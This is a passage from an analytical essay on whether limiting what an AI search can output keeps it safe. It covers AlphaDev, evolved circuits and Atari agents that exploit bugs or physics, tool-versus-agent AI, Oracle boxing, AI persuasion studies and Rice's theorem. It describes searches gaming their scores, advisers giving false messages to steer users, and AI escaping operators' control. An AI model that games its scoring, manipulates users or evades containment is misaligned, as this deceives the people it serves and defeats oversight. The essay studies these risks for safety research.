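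The fixed set of numbers may also keep the search from finding a fast method that uses other numbers. Fawzi and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could search for the set as well. They already reduce this limitation by rewriting the problem in about 100,000 different coordinate systems. A method that uses only whole numbers from −2 to 2 in one of these systems can contain other whole numbers when translated back, so the program can return methods that the original list of moves seems to exclude. The exact check covers these methods too. Some tasks, such as sorting, are out of reach whatever numbers the designer allows, because no move can compare two numbers and act on the result.

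In a further experiment, the score also rewarded speed on a particular graphics processor or on one of Google's AI chips, so the system had to compile and run its methods to score them. This was still harmless because the code could only multiply matrices.

### AlphaDev and processor instructions

AlphaDev, another DeepMind program based on AlphaZero, searches among the instructions of an ordinary computer processor. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it to find programs that sort very short lists, a step that larger sorting programs repeat many times. Each move adds one instruction to the program. The instructions come from a subset of those for x86 processors, the family in most desktop computers. They include copying a value, comparing two values, copying a value only if a comparison had a certain result,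 and jumping to another part of the program.

Processors of this family also have instructions that hand control to the operating system, and these would do the same job as Run in the tiny text language. The effect guarantee thus depends on which instructions the designer leaves out and where the remaining ones can write. Copying a value is harmless if it can only go to a few listed places, as in AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers, which uses three memory locations and four of the processor's internal storage slots. If the same instruction could write to any address, it could overwrite other data.

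*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* lists further restrictions in its methods section. Some remove illegal instructions, such as a direct comparison of two memory locations. Another allows a program to read and write each memory location only once. This last restriction speeds up the search, but it excludes every program that reads or writes a location more than once, including any that might be faster.

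AlphaDev scores a sorting program partly by running it on a complete set of test cases. The set grows from 4,683 cases for six numbers to 47,293 for seven. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that for programs of this type, lists of only zeros and ones are enough, which cuts the tests to 64 for six numbers and 128 for seven. For programs that decode numbers from a compressed format, they used 80 test inputs that cover common cases. Five bytes of input can take more than a trillion forms, so those 80 tests are much weaker evidence that a program is correct.

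AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Its program for five numbers has 42 instead of 46, and its program for four matches the human version at 28. One of its improvements replaces the smallest of A, B and C with the smaller of A and B. This works because an earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C. Without that step, the inputs 2, 3, 1 would come out as 2, 3, 2, losing the 1. The fragment uses only permitted instructions, but whether it preserves the data depends on the code before it.

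Mankowitz and colleagues translated the sorting programs into C++ and submitted them for review, and the programs became part of LLVM's standard C++ library, which millions of developers and applications use. Sorting five items became up to 70% faster, and sorting more than 250,000 items became about 1.7% faster. However, they also measured a 1.2% slowdown when sorting 262,144 decimal numbers on an Intel Skylake processor. A sorting error in such a widely used library could corrupt data in programs that AlphaDev's designers had never heard of. The restricted instructions don't rule out such errors, so preventing them depends on the complete tests and the human review.

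### Language models and restricted grammars

Language models are good at many programming tasks, but they don't reliably keep to a small language. According to *Narcissus* (2026), even a strong model that has the full grammar in its prompt tends to use familiar functions that the grammar doesn't contain, such as one that splits text. A program with such a function cannot run. The limit here comes from the interpreter, because the model can write any text.

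Another approach keeps the search inside the grammar and uses the model's guesses only to decide which programs to try first, much as AlphaZero's network ranks moves that the rules engine has already found legal. The guesses can't add operations to the grammar, but *Narcissus* warns that an operation missing from every guess may get so little weight that the search never uses it. This happens just when the guesses are wrong and the search needs to correct them.

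Designers can also forbid particular combinations of operations. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) develops such rules to make searches faster. In the tiny text language, forbidding Upper directly inside Upper would remove Upper(Upper(x)) without losing any result. The same technique could help meet the safe combinations condition, for example by allowing a program to read a private file or to send a message, but never to send the file's contents. Someone would first have to work out which combinations are dangerous.

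Much of the field is moving away from small languages. *Dr. Boot* (2025) explains that earlier systems mostly needed them because the search space of a regular programming language was too large, and that researchers now use language models to search it. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) likewise describes language models for code as an alternative that needs no domain-specific language. This removes the main practical reason for restricting the language. Without that restriction, designers also lose a limit on programs' effects that they hadn't needed to build separately, since a language like Python has standard library functions that do exactly what Run does.

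## Circuits and video games where permitted inputs had unforeseen effects

A designer who has checked every operation in a small language still relies on the interpreter to carry out those operations as described. This faithful execution condition can fail even when the search space stays exactly as designed. The best-known failures come from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidates and make new ones by copying the better candidates with random changes. The scores are the only information these algorithms use about a problem.

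### A tone detector on a reconfigurable chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip with a 64 × 64 grid of cells. Software sets the switches that determine each cell's logical function and how it exchanges signals with its four neighbours. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, controlled by 1,800 bits. Each candidate circuit is a string of 1,800 zeros and ones, so the search space has 2¹⁸⁰⁰ members, or about 10⁵⁴². No string can damage the chip, because its internal connections run one way and two outputs can never be connected to each other. The algorithm could therefore try any string without a legality check.

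The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had none. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, so even the faster tone takes at least 20,000 times as long to complete a cycle.

The algorithm began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score depended on how much the average voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the rest were offspring of the higher scorers, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

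None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

He then held cells at constant values, one after another, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of them. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. One was essential even though no neighbour used its output. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

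Every candidate was a list of switch settings, as Thompson had specified, but the physics of the chip determined what those settings did. Although the manufacturer meant each cell to produce a 0 or 1, its transistors can also produce voltages in between. The algorithm kept any behaviour that raised the score, so a transition function written in terms of zeros and ones would have left out part of what made the circuit work.

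Thompson's circuit was less fragile than some later accounts suggest. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range it had experienced during evolution, and made brief errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, write that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and exploited the peculiarities of one chip.

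### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar experiment with ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but the board had none. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target.

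Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The printed metal tracks on the board served as an aerial, although the list of parts did not include one. These circuits scored well partly because the scoring function rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. Layzell had added that reward because preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation had no partial successes to build on. Each measurement also lasted only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

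This is the evolved radio that Everitt and Hutter cite when they warn that action-observation grounding may fail in real machines. In popular writing about AI risk, How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes a "reliable sine wave" almost indistinguishable from the output of an engineer-designed oscillator, but Bird and Layzell report weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuits found an unplanned source of input, but they were poor oscillators.

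Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because current had been flowing through it. Some stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. One of these worked again, whether or not the iron was on, after the computer reloaded the circuit's switch settings, but only if it set the switches in the original order. The switch settings alone therefore did not determine what the circuit would do.

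Removing an action from the list may not remove its effect either. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm that moved a small box around a table. The experimenters disabled the command to open and close the gripper, expecting the arm only to push the box. The search found a way for the arm to use its remaining movements to strike the box so that it forced the gripper open and lodged inside.

None of this was dangerous, because the evolved circuits worked with small voltages and their outputs led only to measuring instruments. The safety came from these limits and not from the list of switch settings, which did not even keep the circuits from receiving radio signals.

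### A scoring bug in Q*bert

A video game runs on digital hardware that suppresses most physical oddities, and a program that someone wrote interprets its inputs. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games. Each network received recent images of the screen and could affect the game only through joystick actions.

The researchers used an evolution strategy, a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s. In each round, it made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with 1.7 million adjustable numbers, let each copy play a game, and combined the 50 best into the next network. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to complete each level. One network learned to complete the first level and then hop around in a seemingly random way. Instead of the game moving on to the second level, the platforms began to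 blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit.

Lehman and colleagues put the previous best result for such programs at about 24,000. The network's average score was much lower than its best scores because it triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games.

| Training run | Average score over 30 test games |
|---|---|
| Best, with the bug | 263,242 |
| Second | 16,673 |
| Third | 5,137 |

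The developers of the original Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug, even though people had been playing the game for decades. Every action that triggered it was an ordinary joystick movement from the permitted list, but a sequence of these movements made the game do something its programmers had presumably not intended.

Another trick from the same experiment is harder to classify. The player jumps off the pyramid to lure an enemy into following, and collects points when the enemy dies. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player loses a life but earns enough points to win it back, which would make the trick a clever use of the rules. Lehman and colleagues write that the game fails to count the lost life because of a known bug. The joystick movements are the same in both accounts, so whether they exploit a fault depends on what the rules were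 supposed to be.

### A distant move in noughts and crosses

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, where the winner is the first to get five in a row. One entry used an evolved neural network that could choose squares very far from the centre. Lehman and colleagues report that it won many games by playing on one of these squares right away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

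Any empty square on an unlimited board is a legal move, however far away, although Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent". The problem was how the opponents stored the board. If a program keeps one byte for every square in a rectangle, a move a million squares up and a million squares to the right needs a trillion bytes, far more than any student's computer had. A program that stores only the occupied squares needs two numbers for the same move.

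The designer of the evolved player could have inspected the rules of noughts and crosses and found nothing wrong. The opponent's program crashed because it had to interpret each move, and no rule limited what a move could do to the program's memory. The rules therefore guaranteed that moves were legal, but this did not help the losing side.

### Weird machines

People have produced far more elaborate effects on purpose. Cowan's *Speedrunners make Super Mario World reprogram itself to play Pong, Snake* describes how players used a fault in an old console game to build small, playable games inside it using only the controller. Game Informer (2015) reports a later demonstration at a charity event, where a machine pressed the buttons and the console restarted into a different Mario game. A controller has only a dozen buttons, but checking what each one is supposed to do would not have revealed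 that together they could enter a new program.

Computer security researchers call the idea behind these demonstrations a weird machine. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* begins with the machine that a programmer has in mind, which has certain states and certain ways of moving between them. The program has to imitate this machine on a general-purpose computer, which can also be in many states that are neither intended states nor brief steps between them. Dullien calls these weird states. If a fault puts the computer into one, the program continues to apply its usual operations, and further input can steer it through states that nobody designed. Ordinary inputs then work as instructions for an unintended computer, which is the weird machine.

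Consider a lift that serves floors 0 to 4 and has two buttons, "up" and "down". The control program stores the floor as a three-bit number from 0 to 7, so 5, 6 and 7 are weird states that match no floor. One programmer writes the rule for "up" as "add one unless the number is 4". Another writes "add one if the number is less than 4". Under the first rule, pressing "up" at 7 gives 0, because three bits can't hold an 8.

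| Stored number | After "up" with the first rule | After "up" with the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | One higher | One higher |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |

The two rules behave identically on every real floor, so no ordinary test would tell them apart. Suppose an electrical fault flips one bit and changes floor 1, stored as 001, into 101, which is 5. With the first rule, a passenger who presses "up" can send the lift towards floors that do not exist. With the second, "up" does nothing, and "down" brings the number back to 4. The passenger has the same two buttons either way, but the reachable set is larger with the first rule.

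Dullien proves a result of this kind for a small program that stores secrets and releases each one only in exchange for its password. He writes the program in two ways and imagines an attacker who can pause it at any point and flip one bit of its main memory. The attacker can obtain someone else's secret from the version that links its records in chains, but flipping a bit in the version that keeps them in a plain table gives the attacker no significant advantage over guessing passwords.

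### Whether fixing the bugs is enough

Many of these cases are bugs that programmers can fix. A better way to store the board would have prevented the noughts-and-crosses crash. In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated robots in a video game learned to wiggle up vertical walls. After the programmers fixed the fault, the robots went back to walking around the walls.

However, each repair removes only the fault that the search has already found. A team once used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each arrangement with a physics model. The algorithm put all the atoms at a single point, which is impossible. After the physicists corrected the model, the algorithm found arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

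According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the idea of weird machines reflects a shift from blaming programmer error to seeing exploitability as a property of the target system, whose own mechanisms an attacker reuses. Dullien likewise holds that few programs can resist an attacker who has enough time to prepare, and that even very simple programs can contain enough for an attacker to exploit. But his plain-table program shows that some programs do resist attack and that their resistance can be proved.

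Verification is most practical when the interpreter is digital, small and precisely specified, because people can then check every possible input or write a proof that covers them all. Lehman and colleagues describe a search that produced a set of signal-routing rules which seemed too short to be correct. The experimenters tested the rules on every possible case, and all the results were right. The rules were short because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, a quirk that the experimenters had not considered.

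A proof about a program also depends on assumptions about the hardware that runs it. Dullien lists hardware faults among the causes of weird states, but his own proof covers only an attacker who can flip a single bit, and it assumes that the processor's internal storage is safe.

A designer's model of a physical device is always incomplete. Thompson points out that designing his circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts can affect one another. A clock, for example, gives each part time to settle, so that describing the circuit in zeros and ones is accurate enough. Thompson deliberately left out such restrictions. Bird and Layzell argue that restoring them would make evolved circuits easier to understand but lose the advantages of unconventional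 designs.

Simulation does not solve this problem, because a simulation can contain only the influences its programmer thought to include, and no programmer would have thought to include the soldering iron. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would weed out circuits that depend on one particular chip, but he acknowledged that no such test could cover every combination of conditions.

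Even so, a designer can set some limits without having a complete model or predicting the circuit's design. A fuse limits the current a circuit can draw from its supply, whatever the transistors are doing, and a metal enclosure weakens radio signals in both directions. But each measure protects against a particular kind of effect, which someone has to think of first.

### Stumbling on a fault and looking for one

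Thompson's algorithm and the Q\*bert network had no concept of electromagnetism or software bugs. They found unforeseen effects by trying many candidates on the real chip or game and keeping the ones that scored well. A search also exploits faults in whatever computes its scores. For example, when Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft in a simulation, some created forces so large that the simulator's value for them overflowed to zero. Lehman and colleagues note that these controllers received perfect scores, although they would have landed a real plane very badly.

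Blind search also needs small steps that each improve the score. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when his scoring method registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, because slight improvements then did not raise the score.

Suppose a fault appears only after a particular sequence of 20 inputs, with ten choices at each step. If every correct input raises the score, a search can find the sequence one input at a time, in at most 20 × 10 = 200 tries. If only the complete sequence affects the score, the search may have to try all 10²⁰ possible sequences, which would take about three million years at a million tries a second.

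A system that understands how a game interprets its inputs doesn't need to work through every possible sequence of them. The people who put new games on old consoles studied how the original game used its memory and worked out which inputs they needed. An AI system that could read a game's code, form a theory about a fault and test it could do the same, even if the early steps earned no points.

The rarity of a fault therefore protects well against blind search but poorly against a system that can reason about the interpreter. Years of ordinary use are less reassuring than they seem, since Q\*bert's developers did not learn of the bug through decades of play. An interpreter proved correct for every sequence of inputs protects equally well against both kinds of search, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

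## Route planners and general advisers that only make suggestions

Google Maps takes a starting point and a destination, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. The driver decides whether to follow it. A suggested route has almost no effect until somebody acts on it, so the safety of such a system depends mainly on the contained use condition, which concerns what people and programs do with the output.

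Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) uses Google Maps as the model for a much more capable AI. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He contrasts a tool with an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only describes it, along with its likely results and some high-scoring alternatives.

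Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all modern software and can therefore choose the second. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect the display to be deceptive, because the program isn't written to maximise anything through the display.

### A loop over all possible actions

Karnofsky had sketched the general version a year earlier, in correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function. It goes through a fixed list called "all possible actions", and predicts and scores the outcome of each. It then reports the action with the highest score through an interface like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows the predicted consequences.

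The loop looks the same for a route planner and a general adviser, but their search spaces are very different. A route planner searches a road graph, which is a set of junctions joined by stretches of road. In a city with a square street grid, a driver going ten blocks east and ten blocks north has 184,756 shortest routes to choose from. All of them are ordinary drives to the same place, and a poor choice usually wastes only some time.

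"All possible actions" includes anything a person could be advised to do, such as changing jobs, taking a drug or starting a war. The output guarantee still holds, but it now means only that the program will recommend something a person could do, which excludes hardly any harm.

In the emails published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky agrees that such a program would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the program itself. Tool mode was supposed to remove the danger of a machine that acts on its own, but it does not remove the danger from the user.

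### Why a general planner has to invent its candidates

A route planner doesn't check every route. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky writes that he would begin with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method. For each junction it reaches, A* adds the road distance from the start to an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. A junction 4 km from the start by road and 5 km from the destination in a straight line gets a total of 9 km. The search continues from the junction with the lowest total, and if the estimates are never too high, it finds the shortest route without trying most of the others.

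A faster version of the algorithm multiplies its estimate of the remaining distance by a weight. With a weight of 1.5, the route it returns may be up to 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. The driver's route depends on the algorithm's shortcuts as well as on the score. These shortcuts can make the algorithm skip routes, but they can't add a road to the map.

A general planner has no such map. If a piece of advice is 100 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings, far too many for any computer to score. The planner needs a way to come up with promising ideas, and Yudkowsky points out that the planner's advice will depend on which ideas that method finds easily.

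His example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns does to the cube. Yet it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software. To improve on human solutions to such problems, a planner would have to do original computer science and write its own programs. The "fixed list" in Karnofsky's loop would then just mean whatever the planner could think up. A later section covers searches over programs, including Nick Bostrom's concern that a powerful search may itself produce an agent.

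Tallinn raised a different problem, with harmless testing. The process of calculating an answer must also be safe, and a system might take over more computers to improve its answer or try the answer out in the world. Karnofsky's solution was to keep the data fixed, though the tool can recommend that people collect more if it would help. This works as long as the scoring only involves prediction. He also expected developers to drop some of the human checks on data collection once experience showed that those steps worked as intended, which would gradually turn part of the tool into an agent.

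### Searching for plans and searching for things to say

The last line of Karnofsky's loop reports the winning action to the user. Reporting a route is simple because a driver can see all of it at a glance. Yudkowsky notes that a chess program's full reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of move sequences. An adviser might also recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify that the protein folds as predicted.

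A natural remedy, rewarding plans that the user can understand, makes the search choose explanations as well as actions, and explanations affect the people who read them. Yudkowsky slightly simplifies an example from a forum comment, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is unavoidable and near, and that this report is 99.999% reliable, because it has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide. That would get rid of the disease at no cost, so the answer scores perfectly.

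In the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, several people objected to the original example. One replied that a tool would keep the search for an answer separate from its presentation, and that somebody would have to deliberately program it to combine the two. Another pointed out that the report in the example seems to fail by its own standard, since the patient learns from it that there is no cure. A defender answered that a designer might ask only for an answer that takes little effort to produce and is technically correct, and a self-fulfilling prophecy is technically correct.

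The example works only if the system predicts how the patient will react and includes that reaction in the score. Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, scores roads and traffic, so it doesn't need a model of the driver's fears, just as AlphaGo doesn't need a model of its opponent's fears.

A route adviser that takes into account how drivers react to its suggestions could go wrong even without a hostile aim. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes and the ring road 35, and the driver will stop 15 minutes for coffee unless time seems short. The adviser tries to minimise the time until the driver arrives.

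| Message | What the driver does | Time until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the motorway, 30 minutes" | Stops for coffee, then takes the motorway | 45 minutes |
| "Take the ring road, 35 minutes" | Stops for coffee, then takes the ring road | 50 minutes |
| "Take the ring road, 50 minutes" | Leaves at once on the ring road | 35 minutes |

A search over these messages returns the third, which is false. A search over routes returns the motorway, and a fixed display then shows the true time of 30 minutes. The driver has a cup of coffee and arrives ten minutes later than they would have with the false message.

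This suggests a partial defence of Karnofsky's tool. A designer can have it search for the plan that would work best if carried out, instead of the words that would have the best effect on the user. The search then ranks an effective plan that sounds appalling above a less effective one that sounds attractive. The user may still overlook a plan's faults, but the search does not favour plans whose faults are hard to notice.

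The defence weakens if the score takes account of whether the user will follow the plan. Plans then score higher for being appealing, so the search is again partly a choice of what to say to the user. Plans can also contain messages to other people, such as a speech that wins over a planning committee. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a powerful adviser is itself an especially useful resource for its owner, so the best plan may be to let the adviser act. An owner who followed that recommendation would turn the tool into an agent without any deception.

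### How far text alone moves people

The user's decision is a weaker safeguard when text can easily change it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers, and they could win bonuses of £1,000. In three of the four experiments, each conversation was about one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, without being told whether their partner was human. A control group discussed something unrelated to politics with an AI.

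In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation. The debaters had less effect, even after training with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI that had to write short messages and wait before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
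|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| Slowed and shortened AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This weakens a safety argument that relies on users to reject bad advice.

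In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. So text can change what people do, although £1 is a small stake.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on a new donation was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation can still matter if it leads to something irreversible, such as signing a contract.

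These results measure how well AI can persuade people when instructed to, so they do not show that an adviser would manipulate its users unprompted. The participants were paid and did not know their persuaders, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Earlier models were not always so strong. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Judges rated whole debates instead of reporting changes in their own views, so the two results are not directly comparable.

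Falling Walls' award profile *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* presents slower and shorter replies as a measure that AI companies and regulators could adopt. The experiment supports this up to a point. Subtracting 4.2 from 13.9 still leaves an effect of nearly ten points, so AI under this limit remains about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater.

### When a program or a crowd follows the advice

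Advice can have unplanned effects even if it misleads nobody. Suppose a short road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, while a longer road always takes 20 minutes. If a planner sends 2,000 drivers down the short road because it is faster when empty, the trip takes them 30 minutes. Each driver received a sensible suggestion, but the designer's model left out the other drivers who received it.

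A program can also take the user's place. Tallinn imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks a powerful adviser which data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sends it. The adviser would still only answer questions, but the combined system would be an agent. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless someone connects the two, and he thought connecting them would be neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

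Yudkowsky's reply gives reasons to expect that people will make such connections. Drivers do not approve each change in a car's fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to review them. Developers keep a person involved only where the person's judgement is worth the cost and delay. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, makes the economic case more strongly, arguing that systems limited to advice will be less intelligent and less valuable than systems that act. Developers have since made such connections in the assistants described in later sections, which call tools and run code. A designer who relies on contained use therefore has to control who can connect what to the adviser, which the adviser's own design cannot do.

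### Limiting the answers

A designer can also limit what the adviser can say. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and concludes that even such an AI presents considerable challenges. The strictest limit it considers allows only a yes or no answer. Each tighter limit removes some ways to do harm but makes the adviser less useful.

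The experiment with the restricted AI suggests that short answers leave less room for persuasion, but they also leave out the explanation a user would need to check the advice. A list of approved answers is a stricter limit. A medical adviser that can only name one of 50 established treatments can't recommend an untested poison or a new cure. It can still name the wrong treatment for a patient, so the designer must know that every treatment on the list is tolerable even when it is the wrong one.

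If an adviser can only answer yes or no, the user has to supply the ideas. A doctor can ask whether a particular drug will work, but the adviser can't suggest one the doctor hasn't thought of. The doctor can get around this by asking for a drug's name one letter at a time. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any of 26 letters, since 2⁵ = 32, so a name of 20 letters takes at most 100 questions. The doctor then has a free-form answer, with the risks that come with it. To prevent this, the designer also has to limit which questions each person can ask, or how many.

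A wrong one-word answer can also do harm. A false "yes" to "Is this dose safe?" may kill the patient. The one-bit limit removes almost all of the adviser's power to argue, but how much harm a wrong answer can do depends on the question, which the user chooses.

A stricter design keeps people from reading the answers. The system writes proofs of mathematical statements that people have chosen, and a simple trusted program checks them. Flattery and threats have no effect on the checker, and it rejects wrong proofs. This meets the condition of contained use far better than a conversation does, provided that the checker has no exploitable faults of the kind described in the previous section. However, users can ask only questions that can be stated mathematically, such as whether a theorem is true, which rules out questions such as whether a drug is safe.

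### Whether a narrow use makes a narrow system

Some people in the AI industry have proposed building very capable AI systems but using them only in ways that seem harmless. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one version, in which a highly persuasive AI would convince politicians around the world to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only talk to people, so it would not need robots or a laboratory.

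The page objects that talking is not a narrow task. To persuade wary people, a system would have to predict their reactions in detail and use those predictions to bring about an unlikely result. Abilities general enough for that would also serve for other problems, including how to escape its operators' control, much as an AI trained to drive red cars could also drive blue ones. The page accepts that a system which only writes proofs might be safe, but says there is no known statement whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. It concludes that people who propose such limits tend to imagine a confined system when considering safety and an unconfined one when considering benefits.

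The best answer is to accept that the system may be general. The containment argument doesn't require a narrow system, and Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed that theirs was arbitrarily intelligent. The argument depends on the range of effects that the output can have. An AI that can drive cars of any colour still can't drive one if it can only submit proofs to a checker. The objection shows that a system with a harmless use isn't necessarily harmless, but it doesn't show that a tightly limited output is dangerous.

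That answer is strong for proofs and fairly strong for a short list of approved treatments. It is weak for the persuasive AI in the original proposal, because that system's purpose is to have large effects on its readers.

The evidence on persuasion partly supports each side. The AI systems that beat the debaters were general language models, which fits the objection. But their advantage seems to have come mostly from writing many claims quickly, and limiting how fast and how much they could write removed it without making the models less capable. Their effects were also far smaller than those of a system that could convince almost anyone of almost anything, so they provide little evidence about such a system.

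The page's standard for usefulness is whether a confined AI could stop other developers from causing a catastrophe, which is a very high bar. Route planners and AlphaDev's sorting programs are useful without doing that. The trade-off is harder to avoid in more ambitious work. If a hospital lets an adviser choose only among established treatments, it can know in advance everything the adviser might recommend. To find new drugs, the hospital has to let the adviser propose things that nobody has checked, and then test each one before a patient takes it.

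## Searching over programs, and systems that rewrite themselves

General-purpose languages such as Python can express any procedure a computer can carry out. The output guarantee for a search over Python programs is only that it will return a Python program, which could be anything from a chess engine to a computer virus. Checking each operation in turn works for a small language but doesn't help here, because Python, like Run, can pass commands to the operating system.

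The designer might instead inspect each program the search produces and discard the dangerous ones before running them. A theorem from 1953 limits how well any such inspection can work.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program and waiting isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow. Even tiny programs can run for a long time before stopping. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) mention one with only five internal states that writes 4,098 symbols and stops after 47,176,870 steps.

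Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem for every program. Suppose a program, Halts(p, x), could always determine whether program p stops on input x. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary(p), which uses Halts to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If Halts returns "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if it returns "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Halts returns, so Halts is wrong about at least one program.

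Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains the word "delete". But "deletes a file when it runs" is a property of behaviour, so no checker can always detect it. Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that simulates p on x without touching any files and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when p stops on x, so a checker that predicted deletions correctly for every program would solve the halting problem.

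### Whether the theorem rules out containment

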